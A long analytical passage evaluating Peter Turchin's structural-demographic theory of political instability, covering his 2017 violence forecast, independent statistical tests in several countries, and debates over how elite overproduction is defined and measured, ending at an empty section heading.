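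In *Multipath Forecasting*, Turchin (2021) tried to replace the single rising curve with a range of possible futures. Weather services run a model many times from slightly different starting points and report how often it rains. Turchin wanted to forecast social breakdown and recovery the same way, giving each path a probability, which the 2010 letter did not do. He built a prototype, set its parameters using American history from the early nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth, and tested it against data from that period. He then ran it forward past 2020 to see how different policies would change the course of instability.

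Turchin's projection for the aftermath of 2020 describes how instability would develop depending on what the country did, and it does not predict a particular event or date. He offered it as an illustration of what a finished version of the model could do. The model's fit to two centuries of American history is weak support, because that history had already suggested the patterns he was trying to reproduce. In 2018, Turchin and colleagues proposed a much harder test, which was to try the method on past upheavals that they had not used to build it.

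### The prediction with numbers

In his January 2017 blog post, Turchin made a testable forecast. Several people had challenged him to be more precise, and the economist David Andolfatto suggested using the violence database to measure the outcome. Turchin reasoned that the spike of the 2020s should be worse than the one around 1970 and perhaps as bad as the one around 1920, which meant more than 100 deadly events and more than 5 deaths per million people over five years. He wrote that if violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025, the theory was wrong.

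Turchin (2026), in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, announces that the prediction has come true, because the latest five-year count has just passed 100. The post does not mention the threshold for deaths. The public version of the records, Seshat's *US Political Violence Database*, gives the date, type and death toll of each event, so both thresholds can be checked. The entries for the last two full five-year periods add up roughly as follows:

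| | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly events | 57 | about 100 |
| Events that killed one person | 4 | about 40 |
| Events that killed two or more | 53 | about 60 |
| Total deaths | 428 | about 350 |
| Deaths per million people | 1.3 | about 1 |

To pass the threshold Turchin set for the theory, political violence would have had to kill about 1,650 people. It killed about a fifth of that number, which is fewer than in the previous five years. Turchin warned in 2017 that modern medicine saves many shooting victims who would have died a century ago, and that a single massacre can distort the death rate. These are fair points, but doctors would have had to save about 1,300 people to explain the shortfall. By the standard Turchin set in 2017, the prediction passed one test and clearly failed the other.

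Even the first result is fragile, because the margin is so small. Two shootings, in Springfield, Missouri, in 2020 and in Jacksonville, Florida, in 2023, seem to appear twice in the database, and other events are missing. It lists three deadly riots with five deaths for the month after George Floyd's death, although Turchin wrote at the time that more than a dozen people had been killed. Seshat describes the records since 2010 as a work in progress and invites suggestions for missing events.

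Much of the growth in the count comes from a new source. About 65 of the events in 2020–2024, but none of the 57 in 2015–2019, come from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), an organisation that monitors political violence around the world. Many of the earlier entries come from lists of mass killings, which omit attacks with a single victim. Only 4 of the 57 events killed one person, which is implausibly few given that almost half of the events in the original database did. The count for the early 2020s may well be closer to the truth, but a similar search might have found many more events in the late 2010s, and much of the apparent rise would then disappear.

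The threshold also compares the 2020s with 1970 and 1920, although Turchin had advised against this sort of comparison across eras in 2012. Nor does it adjust for population. The United States has about three times as many people as in 1920, so 100 events now are about a third as many per person as 100 events were then.

Turchin also wrote in 2012 that no single kind of violence had dominated the earlier peaks. If a new peak was coming, riots and other kinds of violence should therefore eventually occur alongside the shooting rampages; if not, the rampages might die out. The next decade would show which was correct. So far neither has quite happened. More than four-fifths of the events in 2020–2024 are classed as terrorism, which includes many shootings at schools, shops and workplaces, while riots account for eight events and lynchings for two. Assassinations have become more common. According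 to the Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?*, the database has seven for these years, more than at the peak of the 1960s and about half as many as in the late 1860s. All seven, however, come from ACLED.

Turchin acknowledges that individuals commit most of the current violence and calls this an interesting new observation. It is also a difficulty for his theory, in which instability arises when frustrated elites organise discontented people. Clionadh Raleigh, who runs ACLED, instead attributed serious American violence to a polarised and heavily armed society. After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, she told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that this violence consists mainly of individual attacks without a shared political agenda.

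Princeton University's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2026) reported in April that its Bridging Divides Initiative considered 2026 to be on a "dangerous trajectory", though further escalation was not inevitable. Turchin and Korotayev's series on peaceful protest ends in 2018, but large demonstrations have continued. The "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration drew millions of people in 2025.

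The 2010 forecast also covered western Europe, where violence in Paris in October 2026 revived interest in Turchin's work. Turchin's *Work on Political Instability* lists an editorial in *Le Point* that credited him with understanding the causes of the chaos, and an article in *Le Monde* that reported sociologists' objections to explaining young people's anger by a surplus of elites. When Turchin and Korotayev published their assessment, the theory had no fully developed model of France, so the credit is for a general diagnosis, not a numerical forecast. Turchin's team is now adapting the theory to twelve present-day countries and plans to publish predictions for the coming decades from each model.

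## What have tests of the theory found?

Turchin and Korotayev's assessment of the 2010 forecast covered a single decade in a few rich countries, but the theory is meant to explain crises in many societies over many centuries. Few researchers have tested it. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026), published in November, surveys research on cliodynamics, Turchin's name for the mathematical study of history. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos searched four databases and every issue of the field's journal, *Cliodynamics*, and found 127 works, 35 of them mainly about structural-demographic theory. Sixteen of the 35 apply the theory to particular cases and eleven are theoretical essays or reviews. Four use computational methods, for example to recognise the phases of a crisis in historical texts, and two put the theory into mathematical form. Only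 two set out to test it, and one of those is Turchin and Korotayev's assessment.

Turchin wrote or co-wrote 44 of the 127 works, and more than half of the 35 works on the theory appeared in *Cliodynamics*. New fields often grow up around a founder. This does not make the results wrong, but it means that few people without a stake in the theory have looked for where it fails. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos classified the works without judging their quality, and another reader might have classified one or two of the applications as tests.

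### Applying a theory and testing it

To apply the theory, a researcher takes a known crisis, collects figures on wages, elites and public debt for the decades before it, and checks whether they got worse. A researcher testing the theory also has to say which result would count against it and check whether another explanation fits the figures equally well. Without these steps, a good fit is weak evidence, because most countries have some worsening trend in the decades before a crisis.

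The economist Timur Kuran raised this problem in a 1992 review of Goldstone's book, which Ortmans and colleagues discuss in their British study. Kuran thought Goldstone explained the historical record far better than rival theorists did, but objected that the book blurred the distinction between explanation and prediction. After an event, people notice the facts that are consistent with it and overlook the others. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found that most applications of the theory report a good fit without saying what would have counted as a poor fit.

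Turchin believes the theory has been tested many times. In *on testing theories in history*, a reply to a critic, he writes that the main effort has gone into American history from 1789 to the present, and that colleagues have applied the theory to other modern societies and many historical ones. In *Response to Lempert*, Turchin (2018) adds that the field is one of the few that encourage researchers to publish hypotheses before collecting data. That practice would meet Kuran's objection, but the national indices published so far have mostly compared the theory with unrest that had already happened.

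Looking back after 25 years, Goldstone hoped for two things from any theory: that other scholars can develop it, and that it can be applied to events its author did not anticipate. Structural-demographic theory has done well on both. But wide use alone does not show that a theory is correct, because a theory can also be easy to apply when it is flexible.

### An independent test on American data

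The other test comes from outside Turchin's circle. In *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (2023), Georgescu, who works at the European Central Bank, compared three predictions from Turchin's work with American data from 1940 to 2016. The first is that an oversupply of labour lowers relative wages. The second is that, as relative wages fall, elites become more numerous while their incomes first rise and then fall. The third is that this overproduction of elites raises the PSI and so predicts unrest. Georgescu concluded that the data support none of the three.

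For wages, Georgescu relied on a 2022 study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They divided Americans into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were immigrants, and examined why the groups' wages changed differently between 1980 and 2016. Automation accounted for 63 per cent of the variance and labour supply for about 11 per cent. Education seemed to explain 75 per cent when automation was left out of the calculation, but only about 18 per cent when it was included. This suggests that less educated workers fell behind largely because machines took over their tasks. Georgescu also points to competition from China, which eliminated 2 to 2.5 million manufacturing jobs in the United States. The decline of trade unions, which Turchin considers important, explains only about a tenth of the rise in income inequality since 1968.

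These figures are weaker evidence against Turchin than they appear, because a comparison between groups cannot detect anything that affects all of them equally. If immigration had lowered every group's wage by 5 per cent, the calculation would give it no weight. In Turchin's model, machines that reduce the demand for labour also create an oversupply of it. Georgescu does have evidence about the whole economy, since automation accounts for about half of the fall in labour's share of American output between 1980 and 2016. That counts against baby booms and immigration as the main cause of falling relative wages, but it is compatible with the rest of Turchin's argument.

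The result for elites is more damaging. In Turchin's model, elites gain from falling relative wages only until their growing numbers outweigh the larger surplus. Simulated average elite income for the United States peaks around 1987 and then drops steeply.

Georgescu replaced the simulated series with measured ones. The measures of elite numbers included the share of households with incomes above 150,000 dollars in 2020 prices and the number of law students per 10,000 inhabitants. For elite income, Georgescu used the share of national income that goes to the richest fifth of households and the earnings of new law graduates. The share of high-income households grew, as the model predicts. The number of law students stayed roughly level until 2009 and then fell. The income share of the richest fifth rose steadily throughout, whereas the model shows a fall after 1987.

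This fall produces much of the rise in the elite term. If the number of elites grows by half while the surplus they share stays the same, the elite term rises to 2.25 times its old value. If average elite income also grows by half, the term does not change. Georgescu's results for the United States were close to this second case. With household data in place of the simulated series, the PSI stays flat from the 1960s to 2020, while Turchin and Korotayev's version climbs steeply after 2010. The version based on lawyers starts only in 2006 and is also mostly flat, with a peak in 2010.

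The household measures are also weak because they use the richest fifth of households, a far larger group than the few per cent whom Turchin calls elites. That group is always a fifth, however many people join the elite, so its share of income could rise even while a growing elite within it became poorer on average. Household income also does not identify those who tried to enter the elite and failed, the people who cause unrest according to the theory. Law graduates are closer to the theory's idea of an aspirant. Their earnings fell to 75 per cent of the pre-crisis level by 2011, but reached 154 per cent of it by 2019, after enrolment had dropped. In this profession at least, the surplus seems to have shrunk within about ten years because fewer people applied.

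Even so, imperfect data are a better guide than none, and Georgescu points out that Turchin and Korotayev did not compare either of their simulated elite series with measurements in the 2020 assessment. The test shows that the steep rise in the American index depends on how Turchin modelled the elites, but it does not prove that elite competition in the United States stayed the same.

Georgescu tested the prediction about unrest more directly, using data on demonstrations in the United States from 1946 to 2018. A regression, a statistical method, estimated how much of the variation in their number could be due to the relative wage, government debt, distrust in government and the share of people in their twenties. Together these explained about 18 per cent of it. Georgescu concluded that such a model might help to explain unrest but would be of limited use for forecasting it.

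The regression leaves out elite numbers and elite income. Turchin and Korotayev had calculated both from the relative wage, so both measures move almost exactly with it and a regression cannot separate their effects. The 18 per cent therefore measures how well the other parts of the index track demonstrations and does not test elite overproduction. Turchin would also expect a low figure, because the theory is meant to predict periods of raised risk, not the number of protests each year. Ortmans and colleagues found that their British figures matched unrest much better when they averaged unrest over five years. But averaging makes any two slow-moving series look more alike, so it also weakens the test.

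Neither Turchin nor Korotayev seems to have published a reply to Georgescu, and none of the 35 works that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos list is one. Turchin warned in a 2010 letter, which Georgescu quotes, against expanding higher education beyond the economy's ability to absorb graduates. Georgescu recommends the opposite, because the demand for skills in the United States has exceeded the supply for most of the time since 1850. This argument holds only while employers keep wanting more graduates.

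### Britain, Chile, Poland and France

Researchers have now calculated versions of the index for several other countries. They could not always find the same data, so they measured the same concepts in different ways:

| Index | Elite numbers | Distrust of the state |
|---|---|---|
| United States | simulated from wages | opinion polls |
| Britain, 1960–2015 | simulated from wages | low turnout at general elections |
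| Chile, 1938–2019 | people above a high income threshold | how much of their money people keep as cash |
| Poland, recent decades | managers, doctors, lawyers and similar occupations | polls on trust in institutions and satisfaction with democracy |
| Poland, from 1950 | simulated from wages | left out |

These are sensible substitutes, but they make it hard to tell whether good fits in two countries confirm the same theory. A researcher who can choose among several reasonable measures is also more likely to find one that fits.

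In Britain, Ortmans and colleagues compared the index with a combined measure of unrest from the archive that Turchin and Korotayev later used. The index rises before the unrest of the 2010s, but it misses the increase in unrest during the 1970s and 1980s and the decline in the 1990s. They note that Turchin's American index also misses the surge of the 1960s and the decline after 1968.

Ortmans and colleagues improved the index's fit to British unrest by raising its three terms to different powers: 3 for the population term, 0.5 for the elite term and 0.2 for the state term. Doubling the population term then multiplies the index by 8, while doubling the elite term multiplies it by only 1.41 and doubling the state term by 1.15. The new curve follows unrest closely, but they chose the powers to produce that match, so it is not independent evidence. The population term did well even without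 this adjustment. It rose until the late 1980s, fell for more than a decade and then rose again, and unrest followed a similar path three or four years later. The British study is therefore stronger evidence that lagging wages and large numbers of young adults lead to unrest than that elite overproduction does.

Chile provides a better check on the elite term, because researchers there counted elites from income data. In October 2019, protests by secondary-school students in Santiago spread across the country. Within three months, Chile had 3,300 protest actions, about nine times as many as in the previous decade. In *Squeezed from the top*, Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues (2024) calculated the index back to 1938 and found that it rose before the 1973 military coup, the 1980s protests against the dictatorship, and the 2019 unrest. They concluded that elite overproduction was one of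 the main drivers of instability in Chile.

Their own statistics give little support to that conclusion. They also estimated a power for each term from the data, getting 0.54 for the state, 0.36 for the population and 0.07 for the elites. A power of zero would mean that the elite term has no effect, and the estimate for elites was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.42). A version of the index with no elite term explained 53 per cent of the variation in unrest, compared with 55 per cent for the full version. The simpler version scored slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises complexity (−69.2 against −67.9, where lower is better).

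Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues give another reason to think elites matter. Elite competition was increasing before the crises of 1973 and 2019, which both led to a change of regime or opened the way to reform. It was falling before the protests of the 1980s, which did not change the country's institutions. Elites may therefore affect the outcome of a crisis more than whether one happens. This fits the theory's account of why protests succeed or fail, but it rests on three cases, and the researchers say it is too early to draw a conclusion.

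Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues also measured unrest in a way that makes the match look better than it is. They divided the years since the late 1930s into three periods (before the coup, the dictatorship and the return to democracy) and counted each event as a share of all events of that kind in the same period. Each period therefore has about the same total unrest, and each of the three crises falls in a different period. The index can show when unrest was concentrated within a period, but not whether one period was more turbulent than another. The researchers also report that their model predicts unrest well from one year to the next. But they used five-year averages, and the averages for neighbouring years share four of their five years, so almost any method would predict the next value fairly well.

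In Poland, Stachowiak and Pasek found that the political stress index rose enormously between 1970 and 1990 and peaked as the communist regime fell. They used the values Turchin had chosen for the United States, so they had not adjusted the model to produce this result. The match in timing is striking, but the parts of the index make it less convincing. Between 1950 and the peak, the simulated elite term grew almost two-hundredfold, while debt grew tenfold and the population term hardly changed. The model implies that 93 per cent of Poles belonged to the elite around 1990, and that political stress today is still 600 times as high as in 1950.

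The real number of elites could not have changed like this in a state-run economy, where workers could not easily find better-paid jobs or start large businesses. Stachowiak and Pasek suggest that the variable may instead measure resentment over low pay, which builds up year after year. That would explain the match with 1989, but the match would no longer be evidence of elite overproduction.

Stachowiak and Pasek compared the simulated elites with official figures on occupations and salaries for recent decades. The two disagree so badly that the model, when started from the observed share of elites in 1998, gives a negative share by 2020. Neither version of the index indicates a coming revolt. The version with measured elites has declined slightly since 2010, although the country has become more polarised and women have marched in large numbers. Stachowiak and Pasek think the model deserves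 further work, but conclude that it needs revision and testing to "erase the impression of a just-so story".

Studies of Britain, Chile and Poland provide some evidence on whether Turchin was right to weight the index's three terms equally, but their results differ. Population contributed most to the index in Britain, the state in Chile, and simulated elites and debt in Poland. In Britain and Chile, where researchers estimated the power to which each term is raised, the elite term received much less weight than the leading term.

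In *Beyond circumstances*, Salerno, Vidal and Andrieu constructed an index for France from 1950 to 2023 to study the slow changes behind individual protests and reforms that repeatedly bring the population into conflict with the country's institutions. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos group this index with the British and Polish ones, and think that together they extend the theory's reach more than they test its limits. The French index could still provide a real test, because its data stop in 2023 and it was published before the violence in Paris in October 2026. Extending it with the same formulas and measures would show whether pressure had been rising beforehand.

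### Crises chosen because they happened

Goldstone studied four early modern states. Later researchers added the American Civil War, the Qing dynasty in China, the later Roman Empire, Russia before 1917, the Arab Spring, Ukraine in 2014 and the national cases above. In all, researchers have matched about twenty crises to the theory. That is a large number for one explanation, but they studied most of these cases because a crisis had occurred.

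Testing the index requires data on decades without a crisis as well as decades with one. In a hypothetical sample of 200 decades from the histories of many countries, 20 contain a crisis, and pressure was high before all 20. If pressure was high in only 25 of the 200 decades, a crisis followed high pressure four times out of five, and the index would be an excellent warning. If pressure was high in 100 of them, a crisis followed only one time in five. That is still twice the overall rate of one decade in ten, but most warnings would be false alarms. The 20 crisis cases are the same in both situations, so they can't show how reliable the warnings are.

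Studies that follow one country for a long time partly solve this problem, since they include calm years as well as crises. Goldstone's index for England was low before the seventeenth century and fell again after the revolution, which supports the theory. However, the mismatches, such as the British unrest of the 1970s, also appeared in the longer modern series.

*CRISES AVERTED* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes four societies where unrest had begun to spread but reforms or other measures stopped it from turning into a major breakdown: early Republican Rome, England in the first half of the nineteenth century, Russia under Tsar Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century. Some of these measures were harsh, including the violent suppression of dissent.

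Hoyer and colleagues consider such cases rare. But their sample consists of 168 periods of crisis, so it probably leaves out societies where pressure rose and nothing much happened. The sample can show how crises differ, but not how often high pressure leads to one. To estimate that, researchers would need to measure pressure in every period of a society's history, ideally without knowing what came next.

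The 168 cases also varied widely in outcome. Some ended in civil war or the collapse of the state, and others in little more than an uprising or a palace coup. According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, a later analysis by Hoyer's team found that the consequences were largely unrelated to one another, so there was no typical crisis. Hoyer and colleagues accept that the theory does not predict what form a crisis will take or how severe it will be. They also allow that some societies grow tired of fighting, which postpones the worst for a generation or two. Because the theory allows so many outcomes, it is hard to name one that would count against it.

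### What missing records can do

Hoyer's team and several other groups take their evidence from the Seshat Global History Databank, which turns what historians and archaeologists know about past societies into standard codes that researchers can compare. Sixteen of the 127 works in the survey use its data. In 2019 a team that included several of the people who built the databank reported in *Nature* that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods, who punish people for treating each other badly.

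The anthropologist Bret Beheim and colleagues then examined the data and found that, for most of the relevant entries, nobody knew whether the society had believed in such gods. The original team had recorded these unknowns as no belief. When Beheim's group used only the known cases, or filled the gaps with standard statistical methods, the result reversed. The original team retracted the paper in 2021.

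Small early societies left fewer written sources than large later ones. If researchers assume that anything the sources don't mention was absent, almost any belief or practice will seem to appear only after a society has become large and complex, because that is when people began to write about it.

The retracted paper was not about political unrest, and its failure does not refute structural-demographic theory, but the same problem could affect research on crises. Hoyer and colleagues measure the severity of a crisis by counting how many of 15 kinds of outcome occurred, including assassinations, epidemics and civil wars. If an epidemic struck a poorly documented kingdom but no record of it survives, and the coders enter this as "no epidemic", the crisis will look milder than it was. A count of popular uprisings would have the same weakness, because court chroniclers had little reason to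 record every village revolt. Modern statistics on wages and debt are far more complete, so this error is less likely to affect the indices for recent decades than the comparisons across thousands of years.

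## Who counts as a surplus elite, and how is the surplus measured?

Researchers applying the theory have used high earners, managers, doctors and law students as proxies for elites. These groups differ greatly in size and may not grow or shrink together, so a country's surplus can grow by one measure and shrink by another.

Turchin defines elites by power. In the 2013 draft of his book on American history, he calls them the ruling class and says their main source of power differs between societies. Bureaucrats largely rule China, Russia and France, while military officers rule Egypt. For the United States, he follows the sociologist William Domhoff, who places the owners and managers of large companies, banks and corporate law firms at the top. They influence politicians indirectly, through lobbying, campaign money and appointments. In *Who Are the Elites?*, Turchin (2016) calls the phrase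 "Trump vs. the Elites" sociological nonsense, because elites are the people who hold power, whatever their tastes or opinions.

Power has no unit of measurement, so researchers have to count something else. The sociologist John Scott points out that Vilfredo Pareto, who founded the study of elites, used "elite" in two senses. The broad sense covered the people at the top of any distribution, whether of wealth, poetic skill or success in crime. Pareto was mainly interested in the governing elite, who hold the key positions of power. Structural-demographic theory is also about people with power, but an income threshold identifies people with high incomes, whether or not they hold power.

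### One country, five counts

Imagine a country with a million workers, in which the number of graduates grows from 200,000 to 300,000 over thirty years. The economy creates more graduate jobs, the number of political offices stays the same, and law schools cut their intake after some bad years. With invented figures, the surplus might change as follows:

| Who counts as elite | Positions | People seeking them | People who miss out | Share who miss out |
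|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% by income | 10,000 → 10,000 | 30,000 → 45,000 | 20,000 → 35,000 | 67% → 78% |
| Richest 10% by income | 100,000 → 100,000 | 200,000 → 300,000 | 100,000 → 200,000 | 50% → 67% |
| Holders of political office | 500 → 500 | 1,000 → 1,500 | 500 → 1,000 | 50% → 67% |
| Practising lawyers | 4,000 → 4,000 | 5,000 → 4,400 | 1,000 → 400 | 20% → 9% |
| Graduates in graduate-level jobs | 120,000 → 186,000 | 200,000 → 300,000 | 80,000 → 114,000 | 40% → 38% |

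By the end, the surplus ranges from 400 to 200,000 people, depending on who is counted. It has doubled among people seeking office or a place in the richest tenth, and more than halved among lawyers. Among graduates in general, more people miss out than before, but they make up a slightly smaller share of those who try.

Some of these differences follow from the definitions alone. The richest 1 per cent always contains 1 per cent of the population, so economic growth can never add enough places for everyone who wants one. If the threshold is a fixed sum of money, growth does add places. According to The Conclave's *How to avoid a civil war*, the number of American households worth more than 10 million dollars, after inflation, rose from 66,000 in 1983 to 693,000 in 2019. In an interview with UnHerd, Turchin described the overproduction of wealthy people who run for political office as one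 part of elite overproduction in the United States. A multimillionaire who runs for the Senate and loses has therefore succeeded by the standard of wealth but belongs to the surplus by the standard of office.

If a researcher counts everyone with a degree as elite, no graduate can fail to join the elite. To find a surplus, the researcher has to treat graduates as aspirants and decide which jobs would satisfy them.

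### Mounk's argument

In a *New York Times* review of *End Times*, quoted by Mounk, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama complained that Turchin finds elite overproduction in so many eras because he has "a flexible definition of 'elite.'" The word sometimes covers the richest 1 per cent, sometimes the richest 10 per cent and sometimes any professional with a degree. Another review, in *Compact*, objects that the book starts with the wealthiest 10 per cent and then adds everyone with any of four types of power, which seems to include academics, journalists and even online influencers.

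Mounk develops this complaint into an argument against the whole thesis:

1. Turchin claims that the United States has become unstable because many more people seek elite status than can achieve it.
2. Elite status can mean a high income or great wealth (the broad sense), or one of a few positions of honour or influence, such as elected office (the narrow sense).
3. In the broad sense, Americans with degrees are no more likely to be disappointed than in the past, so the thesis is false.
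4. In the narrow sense, there have always been more people who want such positions than positions, so this cannot explain why the country is less stable now.
5. The thesis therefore seems plausible only because Turchin switches between the two senses.

For the third step, Mounk cites a median household income of 117,600 dollars for Americans with a bachelor's degree and 172,100 for those with a professional degree, compared with 80,610 for all households. He adds that only about 5 per cent of recent graduates were unemployed. These figures show that American graduates are far better off than the South Korean law graduates of 1960 whom Huntington described. They are weaker evidence of whether the graduates got what they had hoped for. By Mounk's own account, about half of working-age Americans now have a college degree of some sort, so most graduates cannot be in the richest tenth even if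 nearly all live comfortably.

The fourth step depends on the word "always". Turchin agrees in Mother Jones's *An Academic's Grand Unified Theory on Why Things Are Getting Worse* (2024) that there are typically more people who want to be elites than places for them, but he claims that the surplus grows in some periods. In the lecture summary *Academic Talk*, he says that the number of positions of real power stays "more or less fixed", so a growing number of aspirants must leave more people frustrated. Even if some people always miss out, the number who do can change from one period to another.

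To rule out such a change, Mounk would need to show that competition for narrow elite positions is no worse than it used to be. He does this for history professorships, where new doctorates outnumbered advertised jobs about as badly in the 1970s as they do now. But competition for Congress increased between 2000 and 2010, when, by Turchin's figures, the number of candidates rose by more than half while the number of seats stayed the same. Neither example is enough to show whether competition has worsened for elites in general.

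Mounk adds that almost all unsuccessful writers and academics in the United States can find decent work, and that most could earn well above the median wage within five years. He also argues that the theory focuses on the wrong people. Frustrated academics may have led Occupy Wall Street, but prominent Trump allies such as Steve Bannon and Kash Patel have little in common with an unemployed historian, and most of Trump's new voters are working class.

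The point about voters is weak, because the theory already predicts discontent among ordinary workers and requires disappointed aspirants only as organisers. The point about leaders is harder to answer. If any leader of a successful movement counts as a counter-elite, whatever their earlier career, every successful movement will appear to confirm the theory. To avoid this, a researcher would have to identify failed aspirants first and then find out how many became political organisers.

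### The replies

Turchin has a good answer to the charge that his definition of elites is flexible. He can say that he always defines them as the people who hold power, and that only the measures change because power rests on land in one society and on company shares in another. His American index also keeps to one definition, using the same equation for elite numbers before the Civil War and in recent decades, although Mounk says he measured elites by income in the earlier period and by rare positions in the later one.

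However, the equation is consistent partly because it derives elite numbers from workers' wages, without specifying whether those elites are senators, lawyers or the richest 1 per cent. Turchin decides who they are only when he looks for evidence to compare with the result. His draft book considers top wealth-holders, law and business students, doctors and the cost of advanced education. All of these have some connection to power, but with so many measures, at least one is likely to rise at the right time. Fukuyama's objection would be much weaker if Turchin listed his measures in advance and reported the ones that fell.

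Goldstone thinks *End Times* itself is partly to blame for superficial dismissals of the theory, because it oversimplified the theory to reach a wide audience. The London *Sunday Times*, for example, ran a headline saying that there were just too many elites. Turchin has also been trying to correct the impression that the remedy is fewer students. He warned in 2010 against expanding higher education too far, but the *Work on Elite Dynamics and Inequality* page on his website lists an October 2026 article in *Le Monde* in which he opposes restricting access to university.

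The economist Noah Smith answers Mounk's third step more directly in Noahpinion's *The Elite Overproduction Hypothesis*, where he measures a graduate's position against what that graduate expected. Suppose two graduates each earn 70,000 dollars in office jobs. If one expected 60,000 and the other expected to be a professor earning 100,000, only the second belongs to the surplus, though Mounk's income figures would be the same for both.

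Smith's account is about people who took humanities degrees in the 2000s. They could expect to become lawyers, journalists, academics, teachers or civil servants. The number of humanities students had just surged when, after the financial crisis of 2008, all of these careers became harder to enter at about the same time. Smith draws on the idea that people expect a long trend to continue, and on the economists Miles Kimball and Robert Willis's theory that happiness is the difference between reality and expectations. In polls in the 2010s, young Americans with degrees said they were slightly less happy at work than those with only a high-school education, despite earning a lot more.

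Smith's best-known example is David Austin Walsh, a postdoc in American history who complained on X in 2024 that he had failed to get a permanent academic job partly because he was a white man. In Noahpinion's *The case of the angry history postdoc*, Smith says he took the idea of elite overproduction from Turchin and changed it. Turchin tends to write about people seeking political office, whereas Smith writes about people with humanities and social science degrees. The two versions need different evidence, and a rise in the number of candidates for Congress would be very weak evidence for Smith's.

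Smith's version fits the 2010s well, but he says he does not know how much of the unrest it explains. Its main weakness is that nobody has measured the expectations. Smith infers them from the popularity of humanities degrees and the frequency of the phrase "a fulfilling career" in books, and both could change for other reasons. A survey that asked students which job they expected, then asked them again ten years later, would be much better. Smith's version also implies that a surplus can shrink without any new jobs if the next generation expects less. Smith thought this was already happening, as students moved from the humanities to more practical subjects.

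### Lawyers

Turchin pays special attention to lawyers. He writes that a law degree is the surest route to political office for Americans who aren't extremely rich, and he points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro had all been lawyers. Lawyers' role in politics is a better reason for counting them than their income. Discover Society's *Rethinking elites* (2014) defines elites as people with vastly disproportionate control over or access to a resource they can convert into other resources. Legal training fits this definition when its holder can turn it into money or office.

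In an essay on AI and social stability, Turchin reports that the United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010, and concludes that the country was already producing too many. The increase alone does not prove this, because a richer economy with more regulation and more companies needs more legal work. The count also leaves out the clearest cases of failed aspirants, law graduates who never found a legal job.

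The pay of new lawyers is better evidence. Until about 1990, starting salaries clustered around a single value, but by 2000 they had split into two groups. In the 2020 figures from the National Association for Law Placement, which collects data on new law graduates, about a quarter of reported salaries were near $190,000 and about half were near $60,000, with almost none in between. Many in the lower group also owed $160,000 or more from law school. Turchin regards the higher group as on the way to elite status, and most of the lower group as future failed aspirants.

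According to a book review quoted by the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2023), most American lawyers around 1960 worked alone or in small firms, and fewer than forty firms employed fifty or more lawyers. Sixty years later, 42 per cent worked for one of the 250 biggest firms or for companies, governments and other institutions. Many lawyers therefore have less independence than their predecessors, which matters if elites are defined by power.

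Neither series has simply kept rising. Growth in the number of lawyers per person had started to level off by about 2000, according to Smith, and law-school enrolment crashed a few years after the 2008 crisis, once students realised there were too few jobs. When a reader of Turchin's essay complained that the salary chart was old, Turchin replied that the most recent data he had seen still had two peaks, with the upper one moving to ever higher salaries but shrinking.

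Fewer people were competing, so the surplus of applicants probably shrank, which agrees with the recovery in law graduates' earnings that Georgescu found. But if a smaller share of new lawyers reached the top group, and the rewards for reaching it grew, competition among those who remained may have become more intense. The number of lawyers cannot measure both the size of the surplus and the intensity of competition.

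### Recent graduates

The most widely cited figures on graduates in general come from the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which tracks Americans aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. It counts them as underemployed if fewer than half of the people in their occupation say that a degree is necessary. If employers began asking for degrees for work that did not need them before, more people could say this, and measured underemployment would fall even though the jobs were the same.

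Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *42% of America's recent college grads* that about 42 per cent of recent graduates were underemployed in June 2026 and 5.7 per cent were unemployed, compared with 4.1 per cent of all workers. In the third quarter, unemployment among recent graduates fell to 5.2 per cent and underemployment rose slightly to 42.5 per cent, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026).

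Long-run underemployment data support Mounk, who cites the New York Fed's finding that graduates are no more likely to be underemployed than they were three decades ago. The rate has also stayed close to its present level in recent years. Its pandemic peak was 43.4 per cent, in October 2020. If underemployment caused unrest, it should have caused about as much in the 1990s as it does now, but the 1990s were calm. The New York Fed also warns that underemployed graduates may not have badly paid or unskilled jobs, and that some move on to other work after gaining experience.

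But the number of underemployed graduates can grow even when the underemployment rate is steady. If 25 out of every 100 young people have degrees and 42 per cent of those graduates are underemployed, there are 10.5 underemployed graduates per 100 young people. If 40 have degrees and the rate stays the same, there are 16.8. Mounk is right that a graduate's chances have not worsened by this measure, but Turchin's theory is about the size of the surplus relative to the whole population.

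Unemployment data give less support to Mounk. From 1990, when the series begins, to 2018, recent graduates had a higher unemployment rate than the average worker in only eight months. They have had a higher rate in every month since January 2021. The gap reached a record 1.8 percentage points in April 2025 and was still 1.6 points in June 2026. Age explains part of the gap, since young people often have trouble finding a first job. A degree still helps, since people of the same age without one had a higher unemployment rate, at 7.2 per cent in early 2026, according to JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*.

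This reversal came too late to explain the protests of the 2010s, when recent graduates were nearly always less likely to be unemployed than other workers. It also doesn't necessarily mean there are too many graduates. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *Class of 2026* (2026) that employers in all industries are hiring fewer people, which hurts anyone looking for a first job, and it doubts that AI is to blame.

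The national averages also combine subjects with very different job outcomes. Among recent graduates in 2024, 65.8 per cent of those with criminal justice degrees and 63.9 per cent of those with performing arts degrees were underemployed. Unemployment was 7.8 per cent in computer engineering, the second-highest of any subject, compared with 2.1 per cent in nursing and 0.7 per cent in special education. Many students had chosen computing because it seemed safer than the humanities. Mounk distinguishes a surplus in particular fields from a surplus of educated people in general. The United States has the first but may not have the second.

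### The warnings of 1976

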